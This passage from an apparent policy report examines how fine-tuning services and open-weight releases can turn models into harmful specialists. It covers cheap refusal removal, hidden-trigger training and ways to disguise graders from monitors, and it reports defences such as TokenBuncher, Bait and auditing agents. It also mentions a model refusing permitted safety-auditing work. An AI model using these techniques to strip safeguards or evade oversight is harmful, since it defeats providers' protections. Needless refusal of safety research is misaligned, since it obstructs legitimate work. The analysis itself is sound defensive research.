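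Saying that a specialist model has "matched" a leading model can be misleading. SWE-2 matches the leaders on some coding tests but falls far short on another, and the SQL model covers an even narrower field. In both cases a skill has spread to another company, and in the SQL case to a small research team, but the leading models' general ability has not spread with it.

Most of that skill came from the starting model, Kimi K3, which already scored 44.2 on FrontierCode, compared with 50 for SWE-2. Publishing a strong open-weight model therefore does more to spread general ability than offering a service that trains it further. The service adds the last few points, but a model may not be good enough to use without them.

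If many customers each train a model for one task, a large share of the leading models' useful abilities could still become available elsewhere at lower cost. But each new task needs its own grader and training material, so these abilities will spread one task at a time, and fastest where results are easy to check.

By the same reasoning, a harmful specialist model would only have to become good enough at one dangerous task, without matching a leading model in general.

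### Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start

If later training depends on what a model has already learned, developers might prevent some misuse by removing dangerous material from the original training data. Later training would then have no such knowledge to bring out, whereas a model that has only been trained to refuse still contains it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea and reports that filtering the original training data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Such safeguards would be especially valuable there, because nobody can supervise what happens to these models after release.

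Restoring a missing fact with rewards alone would be hard, as the formula for k attempts shows. If the fact is one of a million equally plausible possibilities, a model that has to guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right on each attempt, and only a 0.006% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts. A grader also can't reward the right answer unless someone already knows it or can test for it.

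Supervised fine-tuning is a more serious threat to filtering, because it can supply the missing text directly. A test of filtering therefore has to measure how much text and training a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. The filter adds little protection if a few documents are enough, but if the model needs a large specialist library, the filter recreates the shortage of data that already holds back small groups in biology. Filtering the original data also can't stop a user from pasting the missing documents into the prompt.

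In experiments on combining skills, Yuan and colleagues' model could not solve Countdown puzzles without the basic skills, which suggests that a developer could block a dangerous skill by removing its components. But the model learned to combine transformations in ways it had never seen. If a developer removes only texts that describe a complete dangerous procedure and leaves every component in place, later training might teach the model to combine them.

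Filtering suits specialised facts that few people need. It is harder to apply to hacking, because hacking combines ordinary programming skills, which are much of what customers pay for.

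## From general model to harmful specialist: evidence from tests

A specialist model is useful to a wrongdoer only if it will attempt the harmful task and can do it well. The first condition usually means that someone has removed the model's refusals. Training can change either property. Many tests don't distinguish between the two, because a model that refuses a question and a model that can't answer it both score zero.

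For questions with a right answer, the relationship is simple:

correct harmful answers = share of questions the model answers × share of those answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful questions and gets half of those right, so it scores 5% overall. Removing the refusals raises the score to 50%, although the model has learned nothing new. If further training improves its accuracy from 50% to 60%, the score rises by another ten points. Training would then have raised the score from 5% to 60%, but 45 of those 55 points would come from the model's greater willingness to answer.

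### What harmful training does to refusals

Feng and colleagues compared how reward-based training and supervised fine-tuning affect refusals, in work they presented at a security conference in The Hague in November 2026. They trained copies of three open-weight models, each with three to eight billion parameters, on the same harmful questions. Every run took less than an hour on the same two processors.

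The effect of supervised fine-tuning depends on how strongly each example changes the model, so the team ran it at three strengths. These are averages over the three models, in percent:

| Training | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | General ability | Harmful expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 | 64.0 | 15.3 |
| Supervised, weak | 29.6 | 44.0 | 61.8 | 34.0 |
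| Supervised, medium | 39.8 | 65.2 | 45.7 | 39.6 |
| Supervised, strong | 42.5 | 67.8 | 41.5 | 24.4 |
| Rewards | 49.1 | 78.3 | 63.8 | 55.2 |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, and another model classified each answer as safe or unsafe. General ability is the average score on two mathematics tests and a test of academic knowledge. For the last column, the team rewrote specialist questions about hazardous subjects to state a malicious purpose, then counted the correct answers.

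Weak supervised fine-tuning left many refusals, while stronger fine-tuning removed more of them but damaged the model's general ability. Reward-based training removed the most refusals, with almost no loss of general ability. One likely reason is that it strengthens answers the model wrote itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text it didn't write. The advantage also held when the team trained only an adapter.

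The team reports that reward-based training caused a "25.2% smaller" drop in general ability, a figure that is easy to misread. It is the difference between two average relative losses, 0.4% for reward-based training and 25.5% for supervised fine-tuning at medium strength. Weak supervised fine-tuning lost only about 4%, which reduces the advantage to less than four points, though it left many more refusals intact.

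The second is a "50.1%" improvement on the harmful expert questions, again compared with medium-strength supervised fine-tuning. This figure is also relative, and the gain was 15.6 points. Much of the gain came from the eight-billion-parameter model, which scored about twice as high with rewards as with supervised fine-tuning. The other two models scored 18% and 25% higher.

Most of the increase from 15.3 to 55.2 in the last column probably consists of knowledge that the original models had and withheld, because their general ability did not rise. The experiments are strong evidence that harmful training changed what the models were willing to do, but weak evidence that it gave them new abilities. The models were also small, and the team trained them on its own machines, so the experiments did not test whether a provider would have noticed the harmful training.

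Refusals in larger models are not much harder to remove. Wallace and colleagues applied reward-based training to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. The model then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed the same. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes researchers who found that an expert needed about ten hours and less than $500 of computing to reduce a model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%, and that the model appeared to keep nearly all of its abilities.

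A wrongdoer may not even have to do this work, because other people have already published versions of several open-weight models that don't refuse harmful requests, and these cost little or nothing to obtain.

The risk from removing a model's safeguards depends on what the model knows. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, then measured dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the safeguards released more dangerous ability in larger models. The same cheap change therefore becomes more serious as open-weight models improve, even if nobody finds a better way to train them for harm.

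### A defence built in before release

Feng and colleagues also propose a defence called TokenBuncher. It relies on the rule that a model learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal rewards. If the model gives nearly the same safe answer to a harmful question every time, the wrongdoer's training has almost nothing to reinforce.

The variety of a model's answers depends on its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

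H = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.056 when one has 99% and the other 1%. Feng and colleagues proved that the change a training step can call for has an upper limit proportional to the square root of the average entropy. Going from the first case to the second lowers that limit by a factor of about 3.5.

The team's first defence, which directly lowered the model's entropy on a set of harmful questions, gave only partial protection. After harmful training, the seven-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe answers to 42% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 79% without the defence. It had become predictable on the questions in the set but not on all the others. The team therefore switched to reward-based training for the defence, rewarding the model for being predictable. Because the model tries many answers during this training,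 the effect carried over better to unfamiliar questions.

The second part of the defence makes a successful attack less useful. The developer adds random noise to the probabilities of tokens that the model almost never chooses when it answers harmful questions. This noise has little effect in normal use. Harmful training moves probability from the safe answer to those tokens, which amplifies the noise, and the model starts to produce gibberish.

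The team tested the protected models against four versions of reward-based training:

| Defence | Unsafe answers after harmful training |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Best of four earlier defences | 52.8% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.6% |

The team's headline figure is a reduction of 52.4%, meaning percentage points. It is smaller than the difference in the table because the average includes models that nobody had attacked. The defence lowered general ability by only 0.2 points. Customers could still train a protected model on mathematics and number puzzles, and the protection remained in place after that training.

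The defense was less effective when the attacker's questions differed greatly from those the defender had prepared for. The share of unsafe answers then reached about 14%, although some additional training on similar questions brought it below 1%. Supervised fine-tuning can still make a protected model give harmful answers, though this also makes the model somewhat less capable. The team warns that attackers may find better strategies.

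That caution is justified because the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks used to test it. Someone who has a model's parameters can do much more than train the model. For example, they can edit the parameters directly or merge the model with another one. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current ready-made safeguards typically fail across the range of such changes. Developers also have to build this defence into an open-weight model before publishing it, because they can't add it to copies people have already downloaded. The provider of a closed model can add or update it at any time.

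### OpenAI's worst-case study

Evidence about ability is harder to collect, because researchers have to try seriously to make a model dangerous. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the resulting models private.

They assumed a wrongdoer with technical skill, good training software, suitable data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own methods for training reasoning models, which are probably better than those available to such a person. If even this training added little, a customer with a few thousand dollars should expect to gain even less.

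OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help they would not otherwise have had in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3, one of its best closed models at the time, below this level in both fields.

### Results in biology

The study used four tests. One has multiple-choice questions about practical, largely unwritten knowledge. Another requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the last two, the model has to work out how to fix a laboratory procedure that went wrong. One of these uses published procedures, and the other uses procedures that aren't available online, which scientists wrote down from their own work.

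Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss with successive additions, and these are the scores in percent:

| Model | Practical knowledge | Long answers | Published procedures | Unpublished procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| + refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| + web browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| + biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
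| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert reference score | 80 | About 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert scores are defined differently. For practical knowledge, 80 is the score of the answers that most experts chose, while the 36.4 in the last column is a score that only about a fifth of individual experts exceeded.

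The largest change in the table came from removing the model's refusals. The original model scored zero on the long answers because it always refused, and removing the refusals raised the score to 62.5 without any biology training. Web browsing added 8.4 points on practical knowledge, and the biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. Some of these gains may be due to chance, since the margins of error on some tests were several points wide.

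Training also helped least where the model was furthest behind the experts. Even with training data prepared specifically for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model scored only 28.2 on published procedures, about half the expert reference score. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help on the practical-knowledge test, so more computing was not an easy way to raise that score.

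The trained model was clearly behind o3 on both tests of laboratory procedures and about level with it on the other two. OpenAI's accounts disagree about which model did better on practical knowledge, but the difference is too small to matter. The study's text puts the trained model one point ahead, while the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's description of the released models, puts o3 ahead.

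SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The trained model generally scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests, but SecureBio's results suggest a smaller gap. SecureBio still judged o3 to be more reliable and thorough overall.

OpenAI also compared the model with other open-weight models, because anyone could already download those. The trained gpt-oss usually scored highest, though often by only a little. It led by 1.1 points on practical knowledge and trailed on the long answers by an amount within the margin of error. Its clearest lead was on unpublished procedures, where it scored 25.7 and the best rival scored 18.4. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability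 to what was already available, without substantially advancing it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

The comparison favoured gpt-oss, because the researchers had not given the other models the same training or browsing tools. Equal treatment would probably have reduced its lead, which is reassuring for the decision about gpt-oss. The comparison is less reassuring about open-weight models in general, because the other models' scores underestimate what a determined wrongdoer could have got out of them.

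The study also offers some evidence on whether it helps to leave dangerous knowledge out of the original training data. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous text out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved several collections of biology text. It had not halved those collections for o4-mini, yet the two models performed similarly on biology after the same training to remove refusals. Halving the text apparently left enough for the model to learn from. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which researchers filtered out text on biological hazards. The filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous abilities later as defences added after the main training did.

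### Results in hacking

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice contests known as "capture the flag", in which the contestant must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software or solving a similar puzzle. They then tested the model on professional-level contests it had not seen.

The training made little difference. The score on professional contests rose slightly, within the margin of error, and was three points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan an attack and carry it out in a series of steps, every model scored zero without help. Supervised fine-tuning and two other methods added at most four points.

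The model had not refused the cybersecurity tasks before, so the researchers had no hidden ability to uncover. Web browsing didn't help much either. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time.

The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon. These weaknesses have little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out multi-step tasks, and the extra contests did not correct them. A better general model might not have these weaknesses, and it would then be better at hacking without any harmful training.

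Repeated attempts can make up for some lack of ability. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional contests. Someone searching publicly available code for weaknesses on a private machine could make that many attempts. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would make the attacker much easier to detect.

### How far outsiders could check the result

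OpenAI asked several outside experts to review its method. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. For instance, OpenAI added biology training that more closely resembled the tests. After the reviewers asked for further checks, it also reran the published-procedures test, because an earlier version had overestimated performance.

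OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare the model's scores with those of o3 and the experts, but can't check how close the model came to the level that would have changed the decision. The test on published procedures was probably important, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

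METR's review was also limited. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

The review also left out a way for dangerous capabilities to spread without a well-funded wrongdoer. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains an open-weight model for its own work and then publishes the result. A wrongdoer would only have to remove that model's refusals, because the start-up would already have supplied the expertise, data and money that OpenAI assumed the wrongdoer would need.

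The study may also have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training collections with gaps, gave the models simple tools, and did not try to restore the filtered documents with further training on text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate rigorously what a model could do after realistic tampering. The study is therefore better evidence of what one very capable team achieved in limited time than of a firm upper limit.

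### Whether the conclusion still holds in 2026

OpenAI found that training added little in these two fields, and judged that the resulting model was not very dangerous. That judgement has become outdated much faster than the finding.

By 2026 open-weight models had become much better at hacking. The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly evaluated Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a company network, in which the model had to get through a long series of steps. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports the average number of steps that models reached:

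| Model | Average step reached |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 |

The later steps are harder because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 was not 60% of the way to the leading models' ability. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

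This test differed from OpenAI's simulated networks, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, in 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five networks without help, though four were relatively easy. The 2025 result is no longer good evidence that open-weight models can't carry out attacks on their own. The best closed models remain ahead, as they were in OpenAI's study. In earlier evaluations, four closed models completed the whole simulated attack, and the two most capable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

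The institutes' results don't contradict OpenAI's finding about training, because the institutes measured how capable Kimi K3 is, while OpenAI measured how much harmful training could add. There is reason to think OpenAI's finding still applies to models that developers have already trained extensively. When Cognition trained Kimi K3 further for ordinary programming, scores rose by only about five points per test. If training for hacking adds a similar amount, most of the danger will come from the general model that the wrongdoer downloads. A few points can still matter if they make an unreliable attack reliable.

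OpenAI's comparison model for biology is also out of date. OpenAI used o3 because it had rated that model below High, but by the time of the study it was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that open-weight models have since moved closer to the leading closed ones. The researchers whom Nexairi quotes on the cost of removing refusals thought the model they tested might help malicious people create weapons. Nexairi is a secondary source, and the quotation doesn't show how much any special training would add.

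Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps. They thought even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer who compares each new model only with the best existing open one could approve every release in such a series. Developers therefore need a fixed limit as well as this comparison, and they should apply the limit to the model after harmful training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for such worst-case tests before every open-weight release.

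### A small specialist for malware

Training on a narrower task produced a clearer gain in 2025. A researcher at the security company Outflank spent about three months and $1,500 training a small open-weight model to write malware, and the model's programs evaded a commercial security product about 8% of the time. The researcher, who used no closed model, was an expert, so the case shows that a skilled person can train a useful specialist model cheaply, but not that a novice could.

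### What a trial with novices found

All of the biology scores above come from written tests, which can't show whether a model's help would make an untrained person do better in a laboratory. OpenAI's definition of High is about that kind of help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested it in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

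This result is important evidence against relying too heavily on written scores. In OpenAI's study, every model beat most individual experts on multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge. If such scores translated directly into laboratory skill, the novices with AI help should have had a large advantage. The result also agrees with the models' low scores on laboratory procedures, which suggested that they were weakest at the practical problems a novice can't solve alone.

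The trial found no significant difference, but it may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. If 20% of novices could complete a task without help and 35% could do so with it, a trial of this size, split into two equal groups, would miss that improvement almost half the time. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a moderate one would still matter if many people tried.

The trial also used mid-2025 models that nobody had specially trained for the tasks, so it did not test a harmful specialist or the stronger general models of late 2026. It did not include trained biologists either, who could recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills that novices lack. A specialist model might help them more, because they would need it only for the parts of the work they don't know.

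A trial of specialized training would compare novices who use an ordinary model with novices who use the same model after that training, with refusals removed from both models. Any difference in the novices' results would then come from the models' abilities alone. Researchers could use harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, so they would not have to build a dangerous specialist model.

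## What a provider can check, and what the law asks of it

Someone who trains a harmful model through a service has to get the job past the provider, which can step in at five points: when the customer signs up, when the tasks arrive, when the grader scores the attempts, when training ends, and when somebody uses the finished model. What the provider can see at each point depends largely on how it and the customer divide the work.

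| Point | OpenAI's service | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account, payment and identity documents | Account and payment details |
| Tasks | The complete file, before training starts | Questions, as the customer's program sends them |
| Grader | Its full definition | Only the scores |
| Finished model | The model, before the customer can use it | The model, while it stays on the service |
| Later use | Every request | Requests on Tinker, nothing after a download |

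### Who the customer is

OpenAI required organisations to verify their identity before they could use reward-based training. Greenblatt went through the process for *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* and reports that someone on the account had to upload photos of an identity document and their own face, which OpenAI accepted immediately. This check links each training job to a person. That may deter people who fear being traced, and it makes it harder for a banned customer to return, but it can't show what a customer intends to do.

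Tinker's written rules require less. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require customers to give accurate account information and confirm that they are not on a sanctions list, and forbid them to hide their identity. The terms don't mention identity documents.

Amazon is more selective with Nova Forge, its service for custom Nova models. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, Amazon's Nova team must approve each customer's subscription.

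### The uploaded tasks

OpenAI starts automated screening of both the training file and the test file when the customer launches a job. A file that passes can be used in later jobs without another delay.

Screening works best against crude attempts. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a supervised fine-tuning experiment in which 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag made a model answer a broad range of harmful requests. A provider that looks only for harmful examples will therefore miss some training jobs that make a model less safe.

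A screener can learn even less from files for reward-based training, because they contain questions without example answers. Suppose a customer uploads 300 questions about making weapons. The customer could use the same file to train a model to answer them or to reliably refuse them, changing only the grader.

### The grader

With OpenAI's design, the provider has the grader's full definition, including any instructions to a scoring model. A reviewer could see whether those instructions give higher scores to refusals or to detailed answers.

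Nova Forge customers, like Tinker's, can keep the grader in their own environment, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025).

Amazon's simpler service, Bedrock, falls in between. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three models that customers can train with rewards: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B. The grader is either another model or the customer's own code, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Amazon advises customers to minimize the code's calls to outside services, so the code can evidently make them, and the real judging could still happen where Amazon can't see it.

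A provider that sees only scores isn't completely blind, however. It generated the answers itself, so it knows which answers the customer's grader preferred.

### Planting answers to test the grader

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) turned this into a defence in *Bait*. They first used a commercial training service to remove a model's refusals for about $20. This raised its harmfulness scores, out of 100, from 5.3 to 53.0 on one test, from 0.2 to 67.7 on another and from 0.3 to 79.2 on a third.

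The defence requires the provider to keep a second model that answers harmful questions. When the customer's task comes in, the trained model writes a group of 24 answers, and the provider secretly replaces six of them with answers from the second model. The customer's grader scores all 24 without knowing which ones the provider planted. The provider then calculates:

reward divergence = average score of the planted answers − average score of the other answers

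Suppose the task is a harmful question and the scores run from 0 to 10. A grader that rewards harmful answers might give the planted ones an average of 8 and the model's own answers, mostly refusals, an average of 1. The divergence is +7, so the provider treats the grader as harmful for this group and reverses the sign of every score. A harmful answer that scored 8 now counts as −8 and a refusal that scored 1 counts as −1, so training strengthens the refusals the customer tried to remove. The provider leaves the planted answers out of the update.

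If the divergence is negative, training continues normally. This should happen with an honest task that the model has begun to learn, because the planted answers will usually be worse than the model's own.

Huang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how often the test misses a harmful grader:

miss rate ≤ 2 × exp(−n × β² / (2 × C²))

Here n is the number of planted answers or the number of other answers, whichever is smaller, β is the average divergence under a harmful grader, and C is the maximum score. With six planted answers, an average divergence of 7 and a maximum score of 10, the limit is 46%, which is a weak guarantee. With 12 planted answers, the limit falls to 11%, but the model can then learn from only half the group.

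In practice the defence did much better than the limit suggests. The team tested it on their own training system, since customers of the commercial service can't change how the provider generates answers. By default, one task in five was harmful and the rest came from an arithmetic card game. A three-billion-parameter model received these harmfulness scores, with lower scores being safer:

| | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
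|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.8 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| After training, no defence | 28.6 | 14.7 | 31.9 |
| After training, with Bait | 6.8 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

The defence missed fewer than 10% of the harmful groups throughout training, and it still worked when the team changed the share of harmful tasks. At first it wrongly flagged up to 75% of the honest groups. This did little damage because every answer in most of those groups scored zero, and reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. The false-alarm rate then fell as the model learned the game.

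The effect on legitimate training was small on all three tasks that the team tried:

| Legitimate task | Accuracy without Bait | Accuracy with Bait | Harmfulness without Bait | Harmfulness with Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 91.9 | 95.7 | 28.6 | 6.8 |
| Simulated household chores | 50.1 | 49.1 | 59.4 | 14.5 |
| Simulated online shopping | 62.0 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 22.0 |

The accuracy differences are within the variation between runs. Protection was weaker and much less consistent on the last two tasks, where the harmfulness scores with Bait varied by 11.5 and 14 points around their averages. Running the second model added 4% to computing time and 47% to memory use, though the team thinks it could reduce the memory use.

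The researchers also tried to evade their own defence by disguising the grader's preferences. At most, about 30% of harmful groups then went undetected. The disguise also gave the model misleading scores, so the model barely became more harmful. The evasion worked better with one planted answer instead of six, and the harmfulness score reached 13.7.

These results are promising, but they assume that an attacker controls only the tasks and the scores. A Tinker customer also writes the training loop. The provider could still compare the two groups of answers, because subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which group scored higher. But the customer's program decides which answers to send back. It can also send examples for supervised fine-tuning, which has no grader to test with planted answers.

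The defence also works only when the rewarded answers are plainly harmful. A provider can use it to recognise a grader that rewards instructions for an attack, but a grader that rewards finding flaws in software looks the same whether the customer wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### The finished model

OpenAI tested each trained model before releasing it to the customer. It lists 13 categories of unwanted behaviour, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. A model stays blocked if its test failures in any category exceed that category's threshold. The customer learns which categories the model failed and can train it again.

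The published list has no separate category for biology or hacking. Tests of this kind mainly measure what a model will say, so a model could become considerably more capable at a dangerous task and still pass them if it refused the harmful requests in the test.

Amazon also runs automated tests on models that customers train in Bedrock. According to AWS's *abuse detection* page, a training job can fail if the model's responses conflict with the original developer's rules, and the customer may still have to pay for the failed job.

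Such a gate is harder to place in Tinker because there is no single moment when the provider hands over a finished model. Customers can query the model during training as well as afterwards, so Thinking Machines Lab would have to check it repeatedly during training to prevent all use of a harmful model.

### An agent that audits training jobs

A standard test can also miss a model that behaves badly only in response to a particular code or phrase. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore had an AI agent do the checking. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after training, write programs, and adapt a test of harmful requests to whatever it found. For example, if the data taught a secret code, the agent could ask its questions in that code. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10.

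The researchers used eight harmful jobs and five legitimate ones, and audited each 20 times. They chose harmful jobs that ordinary content filters could not detect. The provider chooses the risk score at which an alarm goes off, and a lower score catches more harmful jobs but causes more false alarms:

| What the agent could use | Caught with no false alarms | With 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
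|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harm test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models and an adapted harm test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The first two rows resemble a release test and a check of the uploaded file. Each catches less than a quarter of these jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the agent with all its tools catches 56.2%. A check that connects the data with the model's behaviour clearly works better than either check alone.

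Now suppose that a provider runs 100,000 jobs and that 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The agent catches 56 of the 100 harmful jobs and misses 44. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 99,900 legitimate jobs, which makes 999. There are about 18 false alarms for every harmful job it catches, so an alarm is right only about 5% of the time. The result depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are:

| Share of jobs that are harmful | Harmful jobs caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
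|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 562 | 990 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 | 999 | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 178 |

A provider that blocked every flagged job would therefore mostly block innocent customers. Using the alarms to choose jobs for human review is more practical. If 1 in 1,000 jobs were harmful, reviewers would check 1,055 of every 100,000 jobs, and about one in 19 of those they checked would be harmful. Lowering the alarm threshold to allow 5% false alarms would catch only four more harmful jobs but add about 4,000 false alarms.

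The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of legitimate jobs, and those audits covered only five different jobs. A provider with thousands of different customers could see a much higher rate. Some legitimate training accidentally weakens a model's refusals, and an alarm about such a job may be useful even though the customer meant no harm.

The agent would probably catch a larger share of ordinary harmful jobs, because the researchers chose difficult ones for their test. All the test jobs used supervised fine-tuning. For reward-based training, an auditor would also want to examine the grader, but on Tinker it would have to rely on the model's attempts and their scores instead.

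### Later use, and what a download ends

If the finished model stays on the provider's machines, the provider gets another chance to notice misuse by checking requests and answers, and it can close the account. For Nova Forge models that run on SageMaker, Amazon uses software to look for harmful content, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

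This works only as long as the customer can't take the model elsewhere, and OpenAI didn't let customers do that. AWS keeps the checkpoints of customised Nova models in Amazon-managed storage, and the software company WorkOS, writing about Nova Forge, reports that Amazon doesn't give customers the parameters.

Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes a command that lets Tinker customers download their trained parameters for use outside the service. Customers can also publish a checkpoint so that other Tinker users can load it.

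Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a hosted training service like Tinker as a stage between letting people question a model and publishing its parameters. The company accepts that training access allows more misuse than questions alone, but considers it less risky than publication because the provider can monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. All three protections end when a customer downloads a trained model, so this argument applies only to models that stay with the provider.

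If the original model is already public, downloading the trained version gives the customer nothing new except what the training added. But Thinking Machines Lab keeps some models closed, and its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* forbid customers to train or download the models they cover.

A provider's written rules still apply after someone downloads a model. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers modified versions of the company's published models, forbids using them to help create weapons capable of mass casualties, attack critical infrastructure or write malicious code. It also restricts removing built-in safeguards. The company would have to find out about a violation and then take legal action to enforce these rules against someone with a private copy.

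The service terms allow Thinking Machines Lab to monitor customers but don't require it to. It can review their use automatically or by hand, and it can suspend an account immediately for breaking the rules. After a contract ends, customers normally have 30 days to download their trained models. Customers whom the company removes for a breach don't, but they may already have copies.

### What the checks cost customers and researchers

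The most effective checks require the most access to private material. An auditing agent that reads a whole dataset would see, for example, a law publisher's unpublished notes or a software company's internal code. Anyone who then reviews the flagged jobs would see such material too, and in the example above, about 95% of those jobs would belong to innocent customers.

Providers compete partly by promising not to look at customers' material. Amazon says its checks on deployed Nova Forge models involve no human review of what users send or what the models answer. This protects confidential information, but it means nobody can read a suspicious exchange and recognise a false alarm. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows Amazon to store or review material in limited circumstances. Thinking Machines Lab reserves a broader right to review customers' material, but promises not to train its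 own models on it or share it with others who want to improve their technology.

Another drawback of planted answers is that they work only if the provider deceives the customer. A company that reads its training records to learn why a run failed could find dangerous text that its own model never wrote. A provider could disclose the practice in its terms without revealing which answers it planted, and the tests against an informed attacker suggest that the defence would still work.

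Checks also take time. Greenblatt's smallest job had 14 training questions and 6 test questions and should have needed about 20 minutes. It took two hours because the preparation before training was slow and a policy evaluation ran at the end.

Safety researchers are especially likely to be flagged because they sometimes have to train models to misbehave in order to study the danger. Greenblatt warned that OpenAI's moderation could hinder such work, but thought the company might lift it on request. Safeguards also limited the auditing study by Egler and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 4 as their auditor because the more capable Claude Opus 4 refused to handle coded messages and material about dangerous weapons.

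Exceptions for approved researchers would help, but someone has to decide who qualifies. Established institutions can prove what they do more easily than independent researchers can, and a malicious customer has an incentive to pose as a researcher.

### When a customer takes on a developer's duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, usually its developer. A training service is not automatically a provider in this sense.

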